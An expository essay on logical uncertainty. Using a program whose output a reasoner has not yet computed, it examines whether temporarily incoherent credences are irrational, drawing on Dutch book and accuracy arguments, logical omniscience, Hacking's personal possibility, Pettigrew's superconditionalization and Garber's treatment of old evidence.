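# Temporarily incoherent credences under logical uncertainty, and how they converge

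## Credences about facts that can be worked out but have not been

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about something that reasoning alone could settle, such as a remote digit of pi or the output of a program whose code is available. People are more or less confident about such matters, as they are about the weather. Probability theory is the usual mathematics of confidence, but its standard form does not allow for partial confidence about these matters. Philosophers, statisticians and logicians have disagreed since the mid-twentieth century about what should replace it.

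Suppose a program p accepts a whole number and outputs either 0 or 1. A reasoner has read the code of p but has not run it on the input 7. Let A be the sentence "p(7)=0" and B the sentence "p(7)=1". After comparing p with similar programs, the reasoner assigned A a credence of 0.8. On another occasion, a different line of thought led the reasoner to assign B a credence of 0.6. The code already determines which sentence is true. Because exactly one of them is true, the credences should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.4. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses a pair of sentences of this form to explain what is wanted from a reasoner who has not finished thinking.

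The mismatch ends once the reasoner runs the program, because one credence goes to 1 and the other to 0. Temporary incoherence is incoherence that comes from logical consequences the reasoner has not yet worked out, and that further reasoning can remove. It is less clear whether the reasoner was irrational before running the program, and whether some temporarily incoherent opinions are better than others.

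### Credences and the laws they are supposed to obey

A credence is a degree of confidence in a sentence, from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, someone who is 80% confident that a possibility holds has a credence of 0.8 in it. Bayesian epistemologists study how credences should fit together and change, and most accept probabilism, the thesis that rational credences obey the laws of probability.

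In *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience* (2018), the philosopher Sinan Dogramaci states the axioms of probability as follows: every logical truth has probability 1, no proposition has a negative probability, and when two propositions exclude each other, the probability of "one or the other" is the sum of their separate probabilities.

Two further laws follow in a few lines. Write Pr(X) for the credence in X. The sentence "X or not-X" is a logical truth and its two parts exclude each other, so

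Pr(X) + Pr(not-X) = 1.

The same reasoning covers any finite list of sentences that are exclusive and exhaustive, meaning that exactly one of them must be true: their credences sum to 1. Now suppose that X implies Y. Then X excludes not-Y, so Pr(X) + Pr(not-Y) equals the credence in "X or not-Y", which cannot be more than 1. Since Pr(not-Y) is 1 − Pr(Y), it follows that

Pr(X) ≤ Pr(Y).

In words, a reasoner who obeys the laws is at least as confident of a consequence as of whatever implies it.

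Credences are coherent when they obey the probability axioms, given all the logical implications between sentences. These implications hold whether or not anyone has noticed them, and the axioms don't refer to what the reasoner has noticed.

### A coin and a computation

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate what is distinctive about logical uncertainty with an imagined computer that has an input wire and an output wire. Someone who knows which algorithm the computer runs can still be unsure of the output for two reasons. They may not know the input, because a coin toss they did not see determined it. Or they may know the input but not have had time to work out what the algorithm does with it, which might be to compute whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even. Reasoning alone can resolve the second uncertainty but not the first.

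Bayesians have a good account of uncertainty about a coin toss. The reasoner lists the possibilities and spreads credence over them. When evidence rules some out, the reasoner sets their credences to 0 and scales up the others until they again sum to 1. With a fair coin, heads and tails each start at 0.5, and after the reasoner looks at the coin, one has credence 1 and the other 0.

Suppose a program p outputs 0 on input 7. The statement "p(7)=1" then contradicts the code just as "2+2=5" contradicts arithmetic, so p(7)=0 in every logically possible case. A coherent reasoner who knows the code is therefore certain of the output before running the program. Running it rules out no cases, so the procedure for learning from evidence correctly leaves the reasoner's credences unchanged, although any actual person would learn something from the run.

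Most practical problems involve both empirical and logical uncertainty. An engineer may not know what reading a sensor will send to a controller, and may also not have worked out what the controller does with a given reading. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz traces the difficulty to standard Bayesianism's assumption that everything is instantly accessible to agents. He thinks it is not obvious that a more realistic model can drop this assumption and still be simple and systematic.

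### Theories, proofs and independent sentences

So far "logic" has meant whatever follows from what the reasoner knows. Logicians make this exact by fixing a theory, which is a set of axioms together with rules for drawing conclusions from them. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by one of the rules. A theorem is the last sentence of a proof. Disproving a sentence means proving its negation.

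The standard theory in this subject is Peano arithmetic. Its axioms describe how each whole number has a next one, how addition and multiplication work, and the principle of induction, which is that anything true of 0 that carries over from each number to the next is true of all whole numbers. Numbers can encode programs and their steps, so "p(7)=0" can be translated into the language of arithmetic. When a program halts, the record of its run can be turned line by line into a proof of what it outputs. Peano arithmetic therefore proves one of A and B and disproves the other, even if no one has looked for the proof. The same goes for digits of pi, since known algorithms reach any given digit in finitely many steps.

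Some sentences, however, are independent, meaning that the theory can neither prove nor disprove them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains that, by Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system within which one can carry out a certain amount of arithmetic has such sentences. Gödel constructed his own examples for the purpose, but there are more natural ones. For example, Goodstein's theorem states that certain sequences of whole numbers always eventually reach 0, however large they grow first. Peano arithmetic cannot prove this, though stronger theories can.

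A reasoner whose theory is Peano arithmetic can give an independent sentence a credence strictly between 0 and 1 and remain coherent, because neither the sentence nor its negation is a theorem. For A and B, coherence requires a credence of either 0 or 1.

### Why coherence demands logical omniscience

Garrabrant and colleagues use a digit of pi to argue that a coherent reasoner must be certain of any fact that arithmetic proves, even if the reasoner has not worked it out. Let D be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7", and suppose that D is true. Then arithmetic proves D, and also the conditional "if 1+1=2, then D". A coherent reasoner is at least as sure of a sentence's consequences as of the sentence itself, so it must be at least as sure of D as of 1+1=2, which means completely sure.

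If D is instead false, the same steps give "not-D" credence 1 and D credence 0. The coherent credence in D is therefore 1 or 0, depending on the digit. Almost anyone who had to bet without calculating would give D a credence of about 1/10, because there are ten digits and no known reason to favour one of them. That credence is incoherent whether D is true or false.

The same argument works with any theorem in place of D, so coherence demands certainty of every logical truth, including those whose shortest proofs would take more than a lifetime to read. Philosophers call this logical omniscience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the worry that a person could meet this demand only by luck or by an unrealistic ability to tell logical truths apart from everything else. Even a machine with unlimited time could not meet it for the full language of arithmetic, because logically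 omniscient probabilities over that language are not computable. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) places this result in a wider study of inductive logic.

Credences that ignore the implication from 1+1=2 to D are incoherent even if the reasoner does not know that the implication holds, because coherence is a relation between credences and logic. The reasoner's ignorance may excuse them from blame. Anyone who wants that ignorance to affect whether the credences are rational must change the laws of probability or hold that rationality requires something other than obeying them.

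### Three ways of falling short

Incoherent credences can go wrong in different places, and the differences affect how easily a reasoner could have avoided the fault.

One form of incoherence is giving a theorem a credence below 1. Dogramaci asks whether it was irrational to be less than certain of Fermat's last theorem before anyone had proved it, and notes that Andrew Wiles's first public proof contained an error. In the program example, either A or B is a theorem, but the reasoner gives neither a credence of 1.

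Credences can also be incoherent because they have the wrong sum. A and B are exclusive and exhaustive, so their credences should add up to 1. Credences of 0.8 and 0.6 are incoherent because they add up to 1.4, as are credences of 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to only 0.5.

Credences are also incoherent when a sentence gets a higher credence than something it implies. Let C be the sentence "p(7) is even". A implies C because 0 is even, so it is incoherent to give A a credence of 0.8 and C only 0.7. Dogramaci's example from mathematics is the axiom of choice, the well-ordering theorem and Zorn's lemma, which look quite unlike one another. They are equivalent given the other usual axioms of set theory, so all three must have the same credence. Before the equivalence was proved, it would have been natural to find one of them more plausible than another.

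These failures often occur together, but not always. A reasoner with credence 1/10 in a true D doubts a theorem and also gives D less credence than 1+1=2, which implies it. In the program example, if the reasoner lowers its credence in B from 0.6 to 0.2, its credences of 0.8 and 0.2 correctly sum to 1. The pair is still incoherent, because the true sentence has credence below 1 and the false one has credence above 0. Correcting the sum takes far less knowledge than correcting the individual credences. The reasoner may need to read only the last line of the code to see that p outputs either 0 or 1 and never both, but to be certain which one it outputs, the reasoner must run the program or find a shortcut.

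Garrabrant and colleagues describe a reasoner that gives both sentences 100% until it evaluates the program, and only then switches to the correct values. Its opinions about p(7) are worthless until that point. They argue that a good reasoner should notice that the two sentences exclude each other, and keep its credences in them from summing to more than 1, well before it can prove either. Credences of 0.8 and 0.2 look like an estimate by someone who has not finished the calculation, while 0.8 and 0.6 look more like an oversight. An account of logical uncertainty should be able to distinguish these two pairs.

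### Good's millionth digit and Savage's bet

The statistician I. J. Good introduced the problem to the literature in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950), which develops a theory of probability as reasonable degrees of belief. His example was the proposition that the millionth digit of pi is a 7. Nobody had calculated that digit at the time, but by the book's theorems the proposition's probability was either 1 or 0. Good remarked that it was natural to say about 1/10 for betting purposes, and that the theory "forces us to reject this judgment".

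Good also proposed changing one axiom so that two propositions must have equal probabilities if you *have seen* that they are equivalent. Under this version, when someone proves a theorem that clashes with a body of beliefs, those beliefs become unreasonable, whereas the original theory would have counted them as unreasonable all along. Good thought the issue mattered in practice. Applied mathematicians and chess players often assume that a theorem is true because it is very likely and checking would take too long. Someone calculating the limit of a convergent sequence may assume that the latest term is close to it only because the last three terms are close together.

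The revised axiom permits a credence of 1/10, but it gives no reason to prefer 1/10 to 9/10 if the reasoner has seen no relevant equivalence. Garrabrant and colleagues make this complaint about later proposals that relax the laws until someone has proved the relevant implication, because those proposals don't specify what the credence should be before the proof.

In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage, a leading advocate of the theory of personal probability, raised the question again. He considered a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi. To comply fully with the theory, this person would have to compute the digit, which would be wasteful if the computation cost more than the prize was worth. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for such costs or whether trying to do so would lead to paradox.

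The philosopher Ian Hacking replied the same year, in a paper reprinted as *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking, 1988). He observes that the problem is entirely general and concerns logical consequence as much as logical truth. He also distinguishes Savage's case from harder ones. For a digit of pi there is a known algorithm, and the only objection to using it is the expense. In the harder cases, there is no known algorithm for finding out whether a hypothesis follows from the evidence, or there is one but the person who has to decide has no access to it. The program p is like Savage's digit, since the reasoner could run it. A mathematician weighing an open conjecture may have no procedure to follow, so advice to finish the calculation before forming an opinion is of no use.

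### Four views of the reasoner's credences

There are four main views of a reasoner who gives credence 0.8 to A and 0.6 to B when A and B exclude each other. The first is that rational credences are coherent at every moment, so this reasoner falls short of rationality. The possibility of a Dutch book (a set of bets, each fair by the reasoner's own credences, that together lose money however things turn out) is supposed to show this. Hacking's reply to Savage suggests a more lenient view, on which credences must fit only the logic the reasoner has worked out so far, and 0.8 and 0.6 may be acceptable if the reasoner has not yet realised that A and B exclude each other. A third view keeps full coherence as the ideal and treats departures from it as more or less serious faults, so 0.8 and 0.3 would be a smaller fault than 0.8 and 0.6. Garrabrant and colleagues propose that a reasoner's credences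 are acceptable, coherent or not, if no efficiently computable betting strategy can make unlimited gains from them over time at limited risk. They call a computable sequence of credences that passes this test a logical inductor.

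## The view that rational credences are coherent at every moment

On the first of these views, a reasoner with credence 0.8 in A and 0.6 in B is irrational even before running the program. The two main arguments for this view, one about money and the other about accuracy, are meant to show that incoherent credences do worse than some alternative in every possible case, so we can recognize the flaw without knowing which case is actual.

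### Paying 1.40 for a prize of 1

The Dutch book argument, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, starts from a link between credences and prices. On the premise as Pettigrew (2020) states it in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, a person with credence 0.8 in A must accept, at any price below 0.80, a ticket that pays 1 if A is true and nothing otherwise. A price of exactly 0.80 is fair. By the same rule, a credence of 0.6 in B makes 0.60 a fair price for a ticket on B.

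Suppose the reasoner buys both tickets at these prices, spending 1.40. The program outputs either 0 or 1, so exactly one ticket pays 1, and the reasoner loses 0.40 whatever p outputs. If its credences had been 0.3 and 0.2, a bookmaker would have bought both tickets from it instead. The reasoner would have received 0.50 and paid out 1.

The bookmaker needs to know only that exactly one ticket will pay, not what p outputs. A reasoner who saw both tickets together would probably notice this too and refuse one of them to avoid the loss, but would still have valued at 1.40 a pair certain to pay 1. Defenders of the argument regard the loss as a symptom of this faulty valuation. Pettigrew, who does not endorse Dutch book arguments, notes that they have attracted many objections. A philosopher who doubts that credences commit anyone to prices will want a different argument.

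### Closer to the truth either way

In 1998, the philosopher James Joyce introduced an argument for coherence based on accuracy, meaning closeness to the truth, instead of money. A true sentence counts as 1 and a false one as 0. The score is the sum of the squared differences between each sentence's credence and its truth value, and a lower score is better.

If A is true, credences of 0.8 and 0.6 score 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.40. If B is true, they score 0.8² + 0.4² = 0.80. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 do better in both cases:

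| Credences in A and B | Squared error if A is true | Squared error if B is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.08 | 1.28 |

A graph shows the reason for the improvement, with the credence in A on the horizontal axis and the credence in B on the vertical axis. The truth lies at (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the line segment between these points contains the pairs that sum to 1. The nearest point on the segment to (0.8, 0.6) is (0.6, 0.4). By Pythagoras's theorem, moving there reduces the squared distance to both ends of the segment by 0.08.

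The argument shows that some pair of credences summing to 1 is sure to be an improvement on 0.8 and 0.6, but not every such pair is. The credences in the last row of the table, 0.8 and 0.2, sum to 1 but are far less accurate than 0.8 and 0.6 if B is true. A reasoner who corrects the sum by cutting its credence in B to 0.2 therefore takes a risk.

It also depends on squaring the gaps. If the score were simply the sum of the gaps, every pair's score if A is true and its score if B is true would add up to 2. No pair could then beat another in both cases, and 0.8 and 0.6 would be beyond criticism. Defenders exclude this simpler measure because of the advice it would give to someone whose credence is 0.8. Such a person would expect an error of 0.32 from keeping that credence, but only 0.20 from jumping to 1, although no new evidence has come in. They want a *strictly proper* measure, one by which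 every credence expects itself to do best. Squared error qualifies. A person with credence x who considers adopting credence y expects a score of

x(1 − y)² + (1 − x)y²,

which is lowest when y = x. Anyone who resists the accuracy argument has to say what is wrong with this requirement, or why the reasoner should not care about accuracy in the first place.

Someone who distrusts the arguments from both bets and scores may still accept, because of the nature of evidential support, that credences should sum to 1 across claims when logic alone ensures that exactly one of them is true. Sturgeon (2023) finds it natural to think that the evidence supports such claims to degrees that add up to full support. If credences should match support, then credences of 0.8 and 0.6 in two of these claims are too high, because they add up to 1.4, which is more than full support.

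### The general theorems

The example generalises to any finite set of sentences. Each possible case gives a list of the sentences' truth values. De Finetti proved that a finite set of credences avoids every Dutch book exactly when it is a weighted average of these lists, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. For A and B, the lists are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their weighted averages are the pairs of non-negative numbers that sum to 1. When the cases are all and only the logically possible ones, the weighted averages are exactly the credences that obey the laws of probability.

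De Finetti also proved the matching result about accuracy, measured by squared error, in 1974. For finitely many sentences, every incoherent set of credences is less accurate in every possible case than some coherent set, and no coherent set has this defect. Predd and colleagues extended the result in 2009 to all continuous, strictly proper measures that add up scores sentence by sentence.

These theorems don't specify which cases are possible. The calculations above used two cases, one for each output. But the code determines the output, so only one case is logically possible. Suppose that p in fact outputs 0. The only list is then (1, 0), and even credences of 0.6 and 0.4, which sum to 1, are less accurate than certainty in A, with an inaccuracy of 0.32 rather than 0. There is also a book against them, since a reasoner who sells a ticket on A for 0.60 is bound to pay out 1, even if neither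 party to the sale can tell. Defenders of the first view need this strict reading to derive logical omniscience, and Hacking and Pettigrew reply that it assumes the reasoner already knows the logic. With two cases, the same arguments support only the weaker demand that the credences sum to 1.

### Infinitely many sentences

A reasoner with an opinion about every output of p has infinitely many credences, in "p(0)=0", "p(1)=0" and so on. The accuracy theorems above cover only finite sets. Kelley (2022), in *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets*, extends the argument to infinite sets by adding up the errors on all the propositions, giving more weight to those that matter more, if some do. She proves that for any incoherent credences over a countably infinite set, there are coherent ones that are never less accurate and sometimes more accurate. If the incoherent credences have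 a finite total error in every case, the coherent ones are more accurate in every case.

However, coherence no longer guarantees safety. One of Kelley's examples can be put in terms of an unknown whole number k. A person gives credence 0 to "k is at most N" for every N. These credences are coherent, but whatever k is, infinitely many of the sentences are true, and each adds an error of 1, so the total error is infinite. Guessing that k is 5 does better, because the guess is wrong about only finitely many of the sentences. Coherence and safety do coincide again for some sets of propositions and some measures of error. Kelley shows this for sets in which exactly one of the infinitely many propositions must be true, and a result by Walsh establishes it for squared error with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

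The half of the theorem that matters for the first view still holds, since incoherent credences always have a coherent rival that beats them. But that rival may itself be beaten, and some philosophers hold that losing to a rival is irrational only if nothing beats the rival. Kelley thinks this defence of coherence is promising but says it needs either further results or a controversial principle about decisions.

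### Falling short without blame

No human being is certain of every logical truth, and no computable reasoner could have fully coherent credences about arithmetic. Defenders of the view that rational credences are coherent at every moment usually answer that coherence is an ideal. In *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, Smithies (2015) distinguishes two things this could mean. Some philosophers regard logical omniscience as a false but convenient side effect of useful mathematics, much as ecologists sometimes treat the size of an animal population as a continuous quantity. Smithies instead takes it to be a true account of perfect rationality.

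Smithies answers the obvious objection, that nobody can be obliged to do the impossible, by distinguishing two senses of "ought". The thick sense concerns praise and blame, and applies only to what people can do. The thin sense describes what a standard requires, whether or not anyone can meet it; in a line Smithies quotes from David Christensen, "we need not grade on effort". For example, people with Capgras delusion cannot help believing that an impostor has replaced their spouse, but the belief is still irrational. Likewise, a reasoner that has had no time to run p may be blameless for its credences of 0.8 and 0.6 and still fall short of the standard.

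Christensen argues, and Smithies agrees, that even if ideals may be unattainable, they need not require certainty of every empirical truth as well as every logical one. In Christensen's example, Kelly sees a grizzly cub close by and knows how dangerous it is to be near one, but she fails to connect the two facts. Cherry knows that being near a cub is dangerous but doesn't know that Kelly is near one. Neither concludes that Kelly is in danger, but only Kelly has reasoned badly, since Cherry merely lacks a fact. Removing every lapse like Kelly's would result in logical omniscience, but it would not tell Cherry where Kelly is.

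Titelbaum, in *Rationality's Fixed Point*, adds that logical omniscience is hard to give up without also giving up other rules about credences. C, the sentence "p(7) is even", follows from A. If a reasoner may have a credence of only 0.9 in "if A, then C", it may also be more confident of A than of C by as much as 0.1, for example with a credence of 0.8 in A and 0.7 in C. So a theory that lets reasoners doubt a logical truth also lets them violate the corresponding rule about how credences fit together, and a theory that let them doubt every logical truth would have no rules of this kind left. This is a strong reason to keep some logical omniscience but a weaker reason to keep all of it, because Titelbaum leaves open whether the requirement extends beyond logical truths that are sufficiently obvious to the person concerned, and the output of p is not obvious to someone who has not run it.

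### Doubting one's own proof

Christensen (2007) only partly supports this view. In *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?*, he defends the study of ideals beyond human reach. He points out that perfect efficiency in cars is impossible, but the closer a car comes to it, the better. But he then argues that ideally rational agents are probably not coherent.

Christensen imagines that he has proved a theorem and checked the proof several times. He should be very confident of the theorem, but he should not bet his house against a nickel on it, since he has missed mistakes in his checkbook despite repeated checking. A trusted colleague then tells him that someone has been slipping a drug into people's coffee, and that it causes reasoning errors in 99% of those who take it without their noticing. Christensen argues that it would be irrational to remain certain of the theorem, even for someone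 who is in the immune 1% and whose proof is flawless. Coherence still requires credence 1. This person may well be able to meet that requirement but would be less rational for doing so, which is a different objection from the usual one that people can't meet it.

Smithies separates two standards. Ideal rationality requires taking the bet, while ordinary rationality, which allows for human limitations, requires refusing it. Schwarz gives a more radical answer in *Christensen on ideal rationality*, writing that "Reasoning is a sign of cognitive imperfection." On his account, an ideal agent is certain of a theorem just by being coherent, not by proving it, so news that its reasoning is unreliable has no bearing on that certainty.

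This may well save the ideal for perfect agents, but it is less helpful for Christensen in the coffee story, whose only reason to believe the theorem is his proof. If he raised his credence in the theorem to 1, that credence would match the ideal, but he would be ignoring good evidence that he might have made a mistake. The analogy with cars therefore fails if we take it to mean that each credence should move as close as possible to its ideal value.

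### What hesitation over a digit of pi shows

So far both sides have assumed that people have credences below 1 in logical truths. Schwarz questions this in *Logical omniscience* (2026). We observe people saying they don't know the twelfth digit of pi, complaining about their change after miscounting it, or blundering at chess. "Credence" is a theoretical term for something that is supposed to help explain such behaviour, so hesitation over a digit does not by itself show that the person's credence in a necessary truth is below 1.

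In some cases the uncertainty is about words. A man walking around in a T-shirt may know that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius but say he doesn't know whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit, though the two temperatures are the same. He is unsure only of what "50 degrees Fahrenheit" means.

Schwarz agrees that this does not explain everything. Suppose a weak chess player makes a move that allows checkmate in two. Someone then explains that the bishop can go to a certain square, that there are only two replies, and that each of them loses. None of this is news to the player, who knew how all the pieces move. Some theorists would say that the player gave some credence to an impossible situation in which the move was safe. Schwarz considers whether this could be a situation where the bishop can't move, but neither that nor any other answer seems plausible to him. He finds a 1982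 proposal by David Lewis more promising. It says that a person's information is divided into fragments which the person fails to combine. But he thinks this is too crude, because people often combine two or three facts and then fail with seven or eight.

Schwarz prefers to explain the failure as a problem of access. People store information in many formats, and a decision may require a particular one. Converting the information may be too hard, or the relevant part may be badly indexed. In the program example, this suggests that a reasoner who has read the code already has the information that settles p(7) but has not been able to put it into a form that can guide a bet.

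This weakens the case against logical omniscience, since an example of someone hesitating is no longer enough to refute it. But the numbers 0.8 and 0.6 must then describe something other than credences. If the reasoner's credences were 1 and 0 all along, something else led it to value the two tickets at 1.40, and it still lost 0.40. Judged by their sum, 0.8 and 0.2 are still better than 0.8 and 0.6, and a standard for credences in Schwarz's sense does not explain why.

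### Advice for someone who has not finished

If rational credences are coherent at every moment, the reasoner should be certain of A if p outputs 0 and certain of B if it outputs 1. But the reasoner would have to know p's output already to follow that instruction. In *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, Skipper and Bjerring grant that ideals are interesting in their own right, but conclude that an account of how limited agents reason and learn must drop the coherence requirement, since a coherent agent has no logical truths left to learn.

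One reply is that a standard for evaluating credences need not also tell people how to form them. Christensen doubts that epistemology's only purpose is to produce self-help manuals. Titelbaum, who assesses states of mind without assigning praise or blame, thinks such assessments still bear on advice, since there would be no pressure to revise a set of beliefs if nothing were wrong with it. The Dutch book and the accuracy scores do at least show that 0.8 and 0.6 need revising. Even Pettigrew, who rejects logical omniscience as a demand on ordinary people, keeps it for agents with unlimited computation and memory, on the ground that they can work out any consequence without using up limited resources.

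Smithies also asks what it would mean for a limited reasoner to come close to the ideal. He imagines someone with a list of 50 theorems and 50 negations of theorems, all so complicated that the person can tell them apart no better than chance. The ideal credences are 1 in each theorem and 0 in each negation, but the reasonable credence for this person is 0.5 in every item on the list. Being numerically closer to the ideal credences is not what matters, because a lucky guesser could manage that.

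Squared error supports Smithies. Credences of 0.5 in all 100 sentences have a total error of 25. Suppose someone instead tosses a coin to guess which sentences are theorems, and puts 0.9 on those and 0.1 on the rest. Their total error would be 1 if every guess were right, but its expected value is about 41. Smithies concludes that credences come closer to the ideal when they rest on better reasoning, and that ordinary rationality calls for the best option within the person's capacities.

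That advice fits the list of theorems well because the person there has nothing to go on. But the reasoner with program p has compared it with similar programs and has some reason to favour A. Under Smithies's standard, the reasoner should adopt the credence that the best reasoning within its reach would support. Whether that is 0.8, 0.7 or 0.55 depends on what counts as good unfinished reasoning, which the laws of probability do not settle because they describe only the finished state.

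## The view that credences must fit only the logic the reasoner has worked out

In his 1967 reply to Savage, Hacking kept the form of the laws of probability but applied them to what is possible as far as the reasoner knows, instead of to what is logically possible. A reasoner who has not noticed that A and B exclude each other can then have credences of 0.8 in A and 0.6 in B without breaking any law.

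### Possible as far as the reasoner knows

Hacking calls a sentence personally possible for someone who does not know that it is false. In *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, Eells restates the usual probability axioms with "personally possible" in place of "logically possible". No credence is below 0. A sentence has credence 1 if its negation is not personally possible. The credence in "X or Y" is the sum of the credences in X and Y if "X and Y" is not personally possible.

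Philosophers often assume that anyone who knows X, and knows that if X then Y, also knows Y. Hacking rejects this assumption, since a person may know both premises and fail to draw the conclusion "simply because he has not thought of putting them together". The assumption would bring back logical omniscience, because a long proof consists of many such steps. Hacking also attaches credences to sentences rather than to propositions, the usual alternative. On a common account, two logically equivalent sentences express the same proposition, so if credences attached to propositions, nobody could know one sentence without knowing the other.

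Pettigrew defines a personally possible world as a way things could be that the reasoner has not yet ruled out, whether or not it is logically possible. The definition does not mention knowledge. People rule worlds out by looking, listening to others and reasoning. In each world, every sentence the reasoner has a credence in is either true or false. Someone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic but has never thought about prime numbers may not have ruled out a world where the axioms are true and there are only finitely many primes, even though no such world is logically possible.

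### Four worlds for two sentences

Suppose the reasoner has not yet noticed that the last line of the code makes p output 0 or 1 and never both. For all it has worked out, A and B might both be true, or both be false, so four worlds are open. The reasoner can spread its confidence over them like this:

| World | Weight | Result of buying both tickets for 1.40 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both true | 0.45 | gain of 0.60 |
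| Only A true | 0.35 | loss of 0.40 |
| Only B true | 0.15 | loss of 0.40 |
| Neither true | 0.05 | loss of 1.40 |

The worlds where A is true have a total weight of 0.45 + 0.35 = 0.8, and those where B is true have 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.6. The Dutch book no longer works, because the reasoner gains if both tickets pay. The weighted average of the gains and losses is 0, so 1.40 is a fair price by the reasoner's own credences.

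The accuracy argument fails for the same reason. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 are still closer to the truth than 0.8 and 0.6 in three of the four worlds. But in the fourth, where A and B are both true, their squared error is 0.52, compared with 0.20 for 0.8 and 0.6. So as far as the reasoner can tell, no alternative is certain to be more accurate.

Now suppose the reasoner reads the last line of the code and sees that exactly one of A and B is true. It strikes out the first and last worlds in the table, which leaves weights of 0.35 and 0.15. These add up to 0.5, so the reasoner doubles them to get credences of 0.7 in A and 0.3 in B. When it later runs the program, it strikes out one more world, and one credence becomes 1 and the other 0. Running the program now rules out a world that the reasoner had taken seriously, just as looking at a coin would.

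### The same two arguments over different worlds

Pettigrew supports Hacking's proposal by asking which worlds the Dutch book and accuracy arguments should range over. Both arguments rely on the principle that it is irrational to choose an option when another is better in every possible case. If only the actual world counted, every choice that turned out badly would be irrational, which is too strict.

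Counting only the worlds that could really have been actual is also too strict. Stokely Carmichael changed his name to Kwame Ture. Someone who doesn't know this might think that Carmichael was a protégé of Ella Baker and that Ture was not. No world that could have been actual fits that belief, but the person lacks information, not rationality. Pettigrew takes rationality to mean doing the best one can with limited resources, as judged from one's own limited perspective. On that account, the personally possible worlds are the ones that matter.

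De Finetti's theorems hold whichever worlds count as possible, so Pettigrew can apply them to the personally possible ones. Under the resulting norm, which he calls Personal Probabilism, a person's credences ought to be a weighted average of the truth values in the worlds the person has not ruled out. The table gives such an average for the credences 0.8 and 0.6.

The norm becomes stricter as the reasoner learns more logic. Let E be the sentence "p(7)=0 or p(7)=1", and suppose a reasoner has credences in A, B and E but has not examined E's structure. All eight combinations of truth values are open, so any credences are acceptable, even a higher one in A than in E. Once the reasoner sees that E means "A or B", only four combinations are left. Its credence in E must now be at least as high as each of its credences in A and B, and no higher than their sum. If it then notices that A and B cannot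 both be true, its credence in E must equal that sum. Credences of 0.8 in A and 0.6 in B are no longer acceptable, because they add up to 1.4 and no credence can exceed 1.

A reasoner who has ruled out every logically impossible world must obey the ordinary laws of probability, and so must be certain of every logical truth. Someone might object that a similar problem remains, because a sentence could be true in all of a person's open worlds without the person realising it. Pettigrew replies that this cannot happen, because the person's own thinking has to rule out the worlds where the sentence is false, and he holds that people can't rule out worlds without realising it.

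### Updating on a logical discovery

To learn from evidence in the usual way, a reasoner needs a credence in the sentence it learns. A reasoner with credences only in A and B has none in "exactly one of A and B is true". The credences of 0.8 and 0.6 do not determine the weights in the table, since other weights would fit them equally well.

Pettigrew's solution, superconditionalization, is a rule for planning how to respond to possible discoveries. A plan is acceptable if at least one set of weights on worlds gives the reasoner's present credences and, once the reasoner deletes the worlds that the discovery rules out and scales up the remaining weights, also gives the planned credences. He shows that plans that fail this test have two defects that passing plans avoid. The reasoner can lose money in every open world through a series of bets, some made before the discovery and some after, and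 a different combination of present credences and plan has a smaller total error in every open world.

The rule allows more than one set of weights. For credences of 0.8 and 0.6, the world in which both sentences are true can have any weight from 0.4 to 0.6, and each choice fixes the other three weights. When the reasoner discovers that exactly one sentence is true, its new credence in A can be anything from 2/3 to 1, depending on that choice. The weights in the table gave 0.7.

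The rule does exclude credences of 0.6 and 0.4, although that pair counted as an improvement on 0.8 and 0.6 in the accuracy argument. Suppose the reasoner plans to move to 0.6 and 0.4 if it discovers that exactly one of the sentences is true. A bookmaker who knows the plan sells the reasoner five tickets on A at 0.80 and buys three tickets on B from it at 0.60, which leaves the reasoner down 2.20. If the reasoner then makes the discovery, the bookmaker also buys eight tickets on A from it at 0.60, for 4.80. The reasoner is now up 2.60, but it has sold three more tickets on A than it bought, and three on B. It must pay 3 whichever sentence is true, so it loses 0.40. If the reasoner finds instead that both sentences are true or both are false, the bookmaker makes no further trades, and the reasoner loses 0.20 if both are true and 2.20 if both are false.

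Before the discovery, credences of 0.8 and 0.6 reasonably summarize the open worlds. When the discovery rules out some of those worlds, the reasoner should keep the relative weights of the rest. Moving to the nearest pair of numbers that sum to 1 ignores those weights.

### Credences in what implies what

A reasoner can also have a credence in a statement about logic, such as "the code implies A", and update on it in the ordinary way. Garber's *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) develops this idea to solve a problem about scientific evidence. In 1915, Einstein supported his new theory of gravitation by showing that it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had established the oddity more than half a century earlier, so Einstein was already certain of it and could not have become more confident in his theory by learning it. He discovered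 that his equations implied the oddity, which a logically omniscient scientist would already have known.

Garber contrasts a scientific robot, which would need a language for every claim scientists might ever make, with a hand-held calculator, where a scientist enters only the sentences that matter to the problem at hand. On the calculator, "X implies Y" is a single unit with no inner structure. Only sentences that are true under every assignment of true and false to the units, such as "X or not-X", must have credence 1. The reasoner can therefore doubt "X implies Y" and still obey the laws of probability over this small language.

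So far, though, "implies" could mean anything. Garber adds the condition that

Pr(Y given X and "X implies Y") = 1.

Under this condition, someone who is certain of X and certain that X implies Y must be certain of Y. If the reasoner is certain what the code is but has a credence of only 0.8 in "the code implies A", its credence in A must be at least 0.8. Garber proves that the condition does not require logical omniscience, because some credences satisfy it while giving nearly every statement of the form "X implies Y" a value strictly between 0 and 1.

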